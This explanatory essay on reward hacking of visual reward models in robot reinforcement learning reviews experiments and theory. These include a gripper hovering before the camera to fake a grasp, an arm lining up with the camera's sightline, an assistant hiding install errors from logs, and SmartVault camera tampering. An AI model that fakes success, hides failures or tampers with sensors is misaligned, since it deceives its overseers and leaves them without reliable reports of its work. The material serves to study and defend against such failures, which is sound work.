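# Could reinforcement learning policies discover sleight of hand against visual reward models?

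## Visual reward models and what would count as sleight of hand

A visual reward model takes camera images of an agent at work, together with a written instruction, and returns a number for how well the agent carried out the instruction. Engineers use that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error in which actions that earn more reward become more frequent. Because the reward depends on what the images show, a robot could in principle earn it by producing the right images without doing the task. Magicians do something similar to an audience, with actions that hide one event and display another. Whether training could discover sleight of hand in robots depends a good deal on how the term is defined, because several simpler failures are easy to confuse with it.

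### The training loop

For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might be given the instruction "Pick up the cube from the table", which *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used for several simulated tasks. The arm is controlled by a policy, a rule that takes in the current observations (camera views, joint positions) and outputs the next small movement. The policy is usually a neural network. The initial policy, before reward training, may move the arm at random or may already imitate human demonstrations. The arm attempts the task while a camera records it. The visual reward model, or judge for short, scores the recording against the instruction. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely, and the arm tries again.

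Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal of this process as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't refer to the cube, so true success (whether the cube actually left the table) affects training only to the extent that $r_t$ tracks it. Researchers therefore measure true success separately, for instance from the simulator's record of where objects are.

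The number of attempts varies a lot. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated arms for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, about 5,000 in all. Lee and colleagues trained a physical arm for 6,000 steps in attempts of at most 70 steps, or fewer than 90 attempts if each runs to full length.

Robotics researchers want automatic judges because otherwise people must label attempts by hand, or engineers must write scoring formulas that take a long time to tune and break easily. With their automatic judge, Lee and colleagues raised the physical arm's success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80% over 20 trials, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 50% with the judge and to 75% with a person.

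### Three kinds of score

The simplest judge measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) in a shared space, where matching pairs lie close together. Their reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

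$$R(s) = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}_s}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_s \rVert}$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the instruction, $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the embedding of an image of the world in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The score approaches 1 as the image and instruction match more closely. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success from prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", but it never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The model scores each image without reference to earlier ones.

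A second design gets a rating from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes text and images or video as input and outputs text. The RoboReward judge receives a video of the whole attempt and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. The rating describes the final state. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means everything asked for is in place. Luo and colleagues refine this slightly by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a judge that splits its probability between 4 and 5 gives a score between them.

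The remaining design estimates progress or success from a few frames. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes eight frames and an instruction, and estimates for each frame how far the task has come and whether it is complete. It learns to estimate progress largely from successful demonstrations, in which the frame halfway through the video counts as half done.

Frame sampling determines which frames the judge receives. If eight frames are spread evenly over a 70-step attempt, about nine steps are left out between each frame and the next. When Robometer supplies a reward at every step, each query includes the first frame and the current one, so every step appears once as the latest image. Luo and colleagues used only the success estimate at the end of the attempt, so the judge received no image of an event that fell between two sampled frames.

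### What the images and the score leave out

Information is lost twice between the world and the reward, first at the camera. A photograph flattens depth and shows nothing behind an opaque object, so many different states of the world produce the same image. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of this problem, called partial observability, for training on human feedback. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user reads only a log. If the log has no message about a package, it looks the same whether the assistant skipped the package or tried to install it, failed and suppressed the error. If the user reads such logs optimistically, training favours suppressing the error.

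The judge then loses more information by reducing a whole video to a number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as equivalence classes, groups of different behaviours that receive the same score. Two videos may belong to the same class even though any person would notice the differences between them.

Lang and colleagues also measure how far an evaluator overestimates or underestimates an attempt. Let $G$ be the attempt's true return, meaning the total reward it should receive, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the return that the evaluator estimates from the observations. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. They had human evaluators in mind, but the same definitions work for a machine judge if its score replaces the person's estimate.

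### Four outcomes with one cube

Suppose first that the gripper lifts the cube and the judge returns a low score, perhaps because the fingers covered most of the cube or the judge missed the moment of contact. This is a pure case of $E^-$, a real success that the judge fails to recognise. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had plainly opened a drawer. Such errors don't give the robot undeserved credit, but they slow learning because the right behaviour goes unrewarded.

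Now suppose the gripper stops beside the cube, the cube stays on the table in full view, and the score is still high. This is a misgraded failure, because the images show the failure but the judge scores it as a success. The same Google model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video, it described the fingers closing on the handle and the arm dragging the box along. Schroeder and colleagues report that general-purpose judges count closeness to an object as a grasp. A careful person would grade these cases correctly from the same frames, so a better judge could too, without a new camera.

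In a viewpoint exploit, the images themselves are misleading. The gripper hovers between the camera and the cube so that its closed fingers seem to hold the cube, though a side view would show the gap. A simulated hand trained on human feedback in 2017 did much the same. Reading the frames more carefully helps little, because the gap lies along the camera's line of sight and the camera cannot resolve depth, but a second camera would reveal it. In practice, viewpoint exploits overlap with misgraded failures. A sharp enough observer might detect the hover from a shadow on the table. When a judge mistakes an obscured cube for a lifted one, as Schroeder and colleagues also found, it is debatable whether the image or the reading is at fault.

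Sleight of hand in the full sense unfolds over time. For example, a low box might sit on the table beside the cube. The gripper closes on the cube in plain view and starts to raise it. As the forearm crosses the camera's line of sight, the fingers open and the cube drops behind the box. The fingers close again, and the gripper rises with its back to the camera. An observer who saw the grasp infers that the cube went up, because the motion hides the drop and shows the lift, much as a conjuror pretends to pass a coin from one hand to the other.

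Unlike the hover, this depends on the order of the frames. A single image of the hover is misleading, but a single image of a raised, closed gripper suggests very little about a cube without the earlier frames. A judge that scores single images, as the CLIP reward does, therefore cannot be fooled by sleight of hand in this sense, though a good pose may easily mislead it. A judge with some form of memory could be. Schroeder and colleagues' judge, for example, receives its own previous progress estimate along with the first frame and the most recent ones, so a mistaken inference could carry forward. They sometimes withheld that estimate during training to limit the bias.

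Under this definition, whether something is sleight of hand also depends on the observer. If the drop happens in open view but between two sampled frames, it misleads a judge that receives eight frames, but not anyone who watches the whole video.

### Hacking, tampering and intent

Once training has made them frequent, the last three of these outcomes are reward hacking, meaning the policy gets high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such behaviour into two overlapping kinds, solutions that satisfy the letter of the objective and solutions that break a constraint the designers took for granted. In one of its examples, a household robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter might push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

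Reward tampering is a narrower term for reward hacking that interferes with the measurement itself, for example by blocking a camera. Researchers disagree about where its boundary lies. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, list the 2017 hand as ordinary gaming of a task specification and treat tampering as a separate problem, while Wang and colleagues put camera-angle tricks and tampering in one category.

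*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers the most usable test. It distinguishes changes to the reward function's code from changes to its input, and counts the latter as tampering when the agent alters the relation between the facts and the input beyond the range the designers intended. A robot may turn its head, which changes what its camera shows, but holding a picture in front of the camera counts as tampering. The hovering gripper is a hard case under this test, since grippers also pass in front of cameras during honest attempts. The drop behind the box need not involve tampering at all, because the camera can keep working as intended.

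In a point especially relevant to robots, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that shares its only camera with the reward function makes it harder for itself to act when it spoils the view. The handicap is smaller if the agent has other sensors. The policies in *SOLE-R1* received joint readings as well as two camera views, so they would still have some information about the arm if a lens were blocked. Giving the reward model more sensors makes it harder to fool, but the problem remains the same in kind, because a policy might tamper with several sensors at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) concerns systems that manipulate several measurements together to create an illusion of good results.

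None of the four outcomes requires intent. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is best by the true objective. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, averaged over attempts, its overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher than the reference's. Neither condition requires a goal, a belief or a model of the observer, though other researchers do include intention in their definitions of deception. Training can therefore produce deceptive inflation by chance. If an attempt happens to end with the gripper in front of the cube and scores highly, the update makes that ending more common. The drop behind the box could arise the same way, provided that the whole sequence, or a rewarded piece of it, occurs at least once during training.

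### Three expectations

Research supports three expectations about where this leads. The first is that policies will learn to look successful on camera, by concealment if necessary, because the reward depends on appearance. The second is that training will mostly make failures that the judge already scores too highly more common, without the policy learning any trick. Luo and colleagues supply the main evidence for this. Schroeder and colleagues represent the third, more hopeful expectation that judges trained on realistic failures, and trained to reason about changes between frames, will remove most of the problem.

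People disagree about whether visual reward models can be fooled in the way human audiences can. Conjuring exploits particular limits of human attention and memory, and a model that reads eight frames may have those limits, different ones, or fewer. They also disagree about how complex a trick training can find. A misleading pose may take one lucky movement, but dropping an object behind a box takes several in the right order, some of which earn no reward until the rest are in place. Finally, they disagree about how well defences would hold up. A second camera or a better judge may catch every trick that today's policies produce and still leave gaps that appear only after a policy has trained against it for thousands of attempts.

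## The view that policies will learn to look successful on camera

People who hold this view argue that a policy trained on a judge's score earns reward for how its behaviour looks. If some way of looking successful is easier than succeeding, training will select it, and nothing in the process counteracts this. The argument applies even to a careful judge, because it assumes only that two outcomes look alike on camera and that one is easier to reach.

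Reinforcement learning can favour an outcome because random movement produces it more often. Suppose a reward model gives the maximum score both to a gripper that holds a cube and to one that hovers in front of it. Early in training, perhaps one attempt in 200 ends in a real grasp and one in 20 ends in a convincing hover (the numbers are invented). The learning algorithm then receives ten rewarded hovers for every rewarded grasp, and each rewarded hover shifts the policy further towards hovering. Once the arm hovers reliably, it already gets the maximum score, so grasping the cube would add no reward. Reinforcement learning can also favour an outcome because it takes less time. If the reward model scores every step, an arm that starts hovering at step 20 collects reward for longer than one that grasps the cube at step 40.

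On this view, trouble should therefore appear first in tasks where the camera cannot distinguish success from an easier substitute. Tasks that depend on judging depth are the obvious candidates, and both main experimental cases involve depth.

### The simulated hand of 2017

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about training agents without a written reward formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The agent starts by acting randomly. From time to time a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output. Most raters were contractors, who typically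 took three to five seconds per comparison.

The reward model turns choices into numbers with a simple formula. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that it assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If raters choose the first clip 80% of the time, the best fit makes $R_1$ larger than $R_2$ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. If they can't tell a grasp from a hover, they will choose each about half the time, and the best fit makes the two rewards equal. Whether the policy learns to grasp or to hover then depends on which is easier to find.

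A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, which fooled the human evaluators. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. The lines made hovering and grasping look different in the image, so the evaluators could again favour the real grasp.

OpenAI describes this case in a few sentences and an animation. It doesn't report the number of raters, the success rates before or after the lines were added, or how early in training the hover appeared. The case is good evidence that training can find a viewpoint exploit, but it gives little idea of how often that happens or how hard the raters were to fool. The raters watched clips of a second or two and answered within five seconds, so fooling them was not a very demanding test.

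In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' robot tasks, the person watched clips, while the reward model took in the agent's observations and actions directly. Such a reward model may well have the information that would expose a hover, but it will still learn to reward one, because it is trained to predict the choices of somebody who missed it. Giving an automatic judge more input therefore doesn't help if its labels come from a person who had less information.

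### The same exploit against a machine judge

In 2025, three students in a Stanford reinforcement learning course tried to reproduce the 2017 exploit with a VLM in place of the human raters. Their main test was FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a red target. Gemma-3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, received rendered images of the scene and returned a numerical reward. An attempt counted as a true success if the gripper ended within 0.05 units of the target.

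Before any training, the students checked how well the judge's reward correlated with the gripper's nearness to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image. It was −0.2 when one lay behind the other along the camera's line of sight, so the judge was useless there and possibly slightly misleading. For randomly chosen positions, it was 0.1.

They then trained a policy on this reward for about 35 hours and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions fell in a narrow corridor that ran from the camera through the target. From the camera's position, the gripper seemed to have reached the target, but it actually had in only 7% of the tests. The arm could do the task, since the students had already solved it with an ordinary reward.

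The countermeasure was described as randomizing the camera, but it used only two views, a front view in half of the parallel copies of the simulation and a side view in the other half. True success rose to 41%, the corridor disappeared, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. The second view helped because a gripper anywhere on the front camera's line of sight to the target looks right from the front, but most positions on that line look wrong from the side. The two cameras' lines of sight cross only at the target, so only that position scores well in both halves of the training.

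This is a student project with one robot task, one judge in the training runs and, because each run was so slow, few runs. It also gives its main success rate as 7% in the results but 0% in the discussion. The correlation of 0.1 for random positions suggests that some of the failure may also have happened because the reward was too noisy to learn from. But noise alone wouldn't line the gripper up with the camera, and the result with two views shows that the same judge could guide the arm most of the way.

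It is less clear that the policy learned a trick. The target is one point on a line of positions that look about equally good, and a policy whose reward hardly varies along that line will usually stop somewhere else on it. Stopping short is no easier than reaching the target, so looking successful was not much easier than succeeding, but many positions looked right and only a few were. That still supports the view, and perhaps makes it more worrying, since a policy can end up looking successful even when doing so takes no less effort than the task. But unlike the 2017 hand, which moved in front of the object, the gripper in FetchReach didn't cover anything up.

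### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues turned the general argument into a theorem. In their model, a human evaluator receives only observations, such as a log file or camera images, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then compares attempts by their expected return under that belief, with some random error. The learning algorithm treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything.

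Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average return as the evaluator estimates it. Write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for the policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors. For every attempt, the estimated return equals the true return plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate, so the averages obey

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

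In this notation, a policy shows deceptive inflation when its $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference policy's. A second failure, overjustification, occurs when its $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The policy makes its work easier to credit and does worse work as a result. For instance, an arm might pinch a cube by one corner to keep it in the camera's view, and drop it more often than it would with a full grip.

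According to the theorem, a policy that is best by the evaluator's estimate but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is truly best but not best by the estimate. The proof follows from the equation above. The apparently best policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. Either its overestimation is greater, which together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is smaller, which together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

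This assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, that the learning algorithm has unlimited comparisons, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the evaluator's beliefs don't depend on which policy is acting. If the evaluator knew the policy precisely and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. For example, an evaluator who knew that an arm drops half its cubes behind its own forearm would give no extra credit for a cube that went out of sight. A frozen visual reward model is far from this ideal because it gives the same video the same score however much the policy has changed.

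In the software example, the assistant earns 1 point for installing a driver. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, because the user would rather know. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and that when the log doesn't mention a second installation, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure.

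A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the user values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver, which is worth +1. The user averages the two and values the hidden failure at −2, so it looks better than a logged one. Over many attempts, the assistant that logs its errors averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the user estimates this correctly. The assistant that hides them averages 3.0, but the user's estimate is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, which is 1.5 too high. Training on the user's comparisons therefore selects hiding.

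This can happen even with a suspicious user, because with these penalties hiding still looks best until the user puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. A very suspicious user creates the opposite problem. If the second installation works only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping after the driver is the best choice but looks terrible to the user.

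| After installing the driver | True value (works 50%, user 50% suspicious) | Apparent value | True value (works 10%, user 90% suspicious) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try the second package, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the second package, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, called overjustification, training selects a fully logged installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least proves that the assistant hid nothing.

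Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving the learning algorithm a correct model of the user's beliefs. This recovered the truly best policy in three of four test settings. In the fourth, which had even odds, the assistant kept hiding its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's choices can't be used to infer separate values for the two cases.

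A blocked camera view can hide a robot's failure, just as a log that records no errors can hide a program's. If a judge gives a middling score whenever the cube is out of view and a very low score when the cube visibly falls, an arm that fumbles half its grasps will score better if its forearm hides the fumbles. This creates an incentive to hide drops, even if the judge's score for hidden cubes accounts for how often they are dropped on average.

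### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version of the same worry in a thought experiment. An AI system operates a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating.

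Some of those action sequences keep thieves out. Others swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the actions are too complicated for people to follow, they can judge the outcome only from the video, which looks fine in both cases.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is sensible to respond by installing more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, but they are not satisfied with this solution. Extra sensors may stop working against a system that can make sufficiently complex plans, and the only way to find out is to try. They also think it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

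They prefer to extract the information from the predictor. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. One could therefore train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there, using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into an answer, while the "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree whenever people judge correctly and differ when a plan is good enough to fool them. If the training answers contain any human mistakes, the human simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does.

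The 2017 reward model was in much the same position, since it was trained to reproduce the rater's judgement, including the errors. A visual reward model that learns from human ratings of video is more constrained, because it has only the video to judge from. At best it can observe the images very well, but in the SmartVault example even excellent observers of the footage can be fooled.

The thought experiment deliberately concerns the worst case. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes the problem as unsolved in the sense that the organisers could construct a failure case for every training strategy they had considered. They add that such cases may or may not arise in practice. A later research note from the Alignment Research Center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same vault example and tries to separate predictions in which the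 diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

This establishes that a policy would gain from looking successful, but not that training will lead it to a way of doing so. The theorem is about policies that are already optimal, and Lang and colleagues obtained theirs with value iteration, which computes the value of every state and then picks the best action in each. Their installation example has seven states and six sensible plans, which is small enough that any trick will be found. A robot arm makes dozens of continuous movements per attempt and may get a few thousand attempts, so it will never try most of what it could do.

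The SmartVault avoids this because it is assumed to have a powerful search procedure and an accurate predictor, so it can evaluate a plan that nobody has carried out. The robot policies described so far learn only from attempts that took place. In the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, training amplified a failure that the initial policy already produced in 14% of its attempts.

The two experimental cases are compatible with this limit, because both exploits were probably easy to reach. As the FetchReach gripper drifts towards the camera's line of sight, it looks closer to the target, and the score tends to improve along the way. The hand could plausibly have slid in front of its object by equally small steps. The drop behind a box doesn't offer the same gradual improvement, because an arm that performs only the first half has visibly dropped a cube, and a sensible judge will mark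 it down. Neither the theorem nor the thought experiment explains how a policy would get past that stage, so they support the prediction of viewpoint exploits much better than the prediction of sleight of hand.

The view is also false if stated without its condition, because looking successful is often no easier than succeeding. The simulated humanoid that learned to kneel from a picture-matching reward did kneel, since there is hardly any other way to look like a kneeling robot. Lee and colleagues' robot arm, trained with an automatic judge, got much better at actually opening a drawer. In cases like these, the reward always depends on appearance, but a policy that learns to look successful also learns to do the task.

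Someone who holds the view can answer that faking success will become easier relative to achieving it. As engineers move to harder tasks, honest success becomes rarer in early training, while a hover stays just as easy. Schroeder and colleagues report robots that hack general-purpose VLM judges, which suggests that easy ways to look successful are not confined to one student project. Search may also improve. A robot that plans with a learned model of its own camera images would be a small SmartVault, and it could find the drop behind the box in prediction, before it had ever released a cube.

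## The view that policies exploit scoring errors and perform no trick

A robot arm can earn reward it doesn't deserve without hiding anything. A policy fails in many ways while it is learning, and if the reward model scores some of those failures too highly, training makes them more common. The usual result would then be an overrated failure, such as an arm opening the wrong drawer in full view of the camera.

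Several research groups support parts of this view, though none presents it as a claim about deception. Lee and colleagues warn that overly generous scores for failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the simulated tests of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), undeserved rewards harmed learning more than missing ones did. Liang and colleagues found on a physical arm that RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. The arm reached 55% success with RoboReward and 85% with their own reward model, Robometer. Luo and colleagues then found the same kind of fault in Robometer, and their experiments are the most detailed evidence for this view.

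### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues placed a simulated arm in front of a cabinet and instructed it to "open the middle drawer". The drawer above was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. They called everything else an "other failure", and in most of these the arm made little progress. They determined all outcomes from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the judges did not receive.

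The arm ran a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random numbers in several steps into a short sequence of movements. This policy had learned only from demonstrations, and it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, running three to five trainings from this same starting policy for each of several rewards, and tested every resulting policy on the same 512 random seeds.

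| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's rating | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are about three to five points. All five runs rewarded with Robometer's success estimate raised both true success and wrong-object failures, and three more runs on a second machine did the same. In the control runs (bottom row), the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures barely changed, so neither the task nor the learning algorithm explains the increase in those failures. True success rose from about 17% to 27% in the Robometer runs, so someone who monitored only that measure would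 have been satisfied with them.

The same behavior appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. They ran 120 trials each for the initial policy, the Robometer policies and the true-completion policies. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials for the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The policies never learned from real images, so the trials don't show what they would learn from a reward model scoring real camera footage. But Robometer made the same error on the real footage. It gave the initial policy's wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for that policy's successes and 0.10 for all its attempts together.

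None of this required a trick, and the scores offer some evidence that the policies didn't find one. In another set of drawer runs, the researchers scored 20,992 attempts by an initial policy and 40 policies saved during training. Of the 256 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 156 were wrong-object failures and 100 were successes. An attempt that faked the opening of the middle drawer, without touching the one above, would have counted as a different kind of failure, and the top 256 included none of those.

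### The reweighting rule

It may seem odd that training on one score should increase both a success and a failure. The explanation starts from an idealized form of training, in which the policy earns reward but pays a price for departing from the initial policy. Let $\tau$ stand for one complete attempt and $r(\tau)$ for its score. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of that attempt under the initial policy, and $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the trained one. Idealized training maximizes

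$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference, so a large $\beta$ means weak optimization.

To find the best policy, suppose the probability of a single attempt rises slightly. The total then changes at the rate $r(\tau) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta$. At the optimum this rate must be equal for all attempts, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one attempt to another would raise the total. Solving for $\pi$ gives

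$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained policy therefore makes the same attempts as the initial one, with each attempt's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, applies the formula to a pair of outputs. If both were equally likely at first, the ratio of their probabilities after training is $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, whichever of them is truly better.

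Next, group the attempts into outcomes, such as successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If outcome $c$ had probability $p_0(c)$ before training, its probability afterwards is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The numerator averages over the initial policy's attempts with that outcome, and the denominator over all its attempts. When $\beta$ is large, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. The fraction then simplifies:

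$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the mean score of outcome $c$, and $\bar r$ is the mean score of all attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Under the approximation with $\beta = 2$ (an arbitrary choice), successes rise from 17.2% to about 19.9% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 16.1%, while other failures fall from 68.8% to about 63.9%. Wrong-object failures grow even though successes score slightly higher on average, because most attempts are other failures, which score much lower than either. The runs that produced the 20,992 attempts show this shift directly.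 On the same test seeds before and after training on Robometer, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, but only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition to explain why chatbots trained on human preferences agree more often with users' false beliefs. They also show that the condition can fail under strong optimization. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so an outcome with a mediocre average but a few extremely high scores can become dominant.

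Luo and colleagues saw something like this when they froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sets of starting noise. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64, while successes fell from 10 to 4. Because true success fell so far, ordinary monitoring would have caught the problem. Weaker optimization is harder to monitor because the error grows while success improves.

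The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the main Robometer runs, the researchers reweighted the initial attempts until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2 points, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. With another reward, a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, the same method predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise.

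### Why the judge looked accurate

Engineers commonly test a judge by how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer reached a respectable 0.850.

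That figure mixes two very different comparisons. The 424 failures comprised 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. Against the others, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. Since the wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, they had little influence on the total:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

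Robometer was good at recognizing when an arm had made no progress, and such failures made up most of the test. During training, however, these failures became rarer as the policy improved, so the distinction that Robometer could hardly make became more important.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, by keeping the images and changing the instruction. With "pick up the cup" as the instruction, average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so the scores did depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still averaged 0.75, and failed attempts that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Both Robometer and RoboReward-8B rewarded opening a drawer more or less regardless of which one it was.

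### Two cubes in competition

A second task shows that the overall mean isn't always the right comparison. The arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose a cube mainly by position. Stacking the decoy therefore tended to replace stacking the target.

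Robometer's scores depended on position too. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, target stacks averaged 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that this arrangement would favour the decoy, and wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. They predicted no increase in this case, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. Their prediction was also correct for a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, and wrong-object stacks again disappeared. Success exceeded 80% in the second and third arrangements. Training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three.

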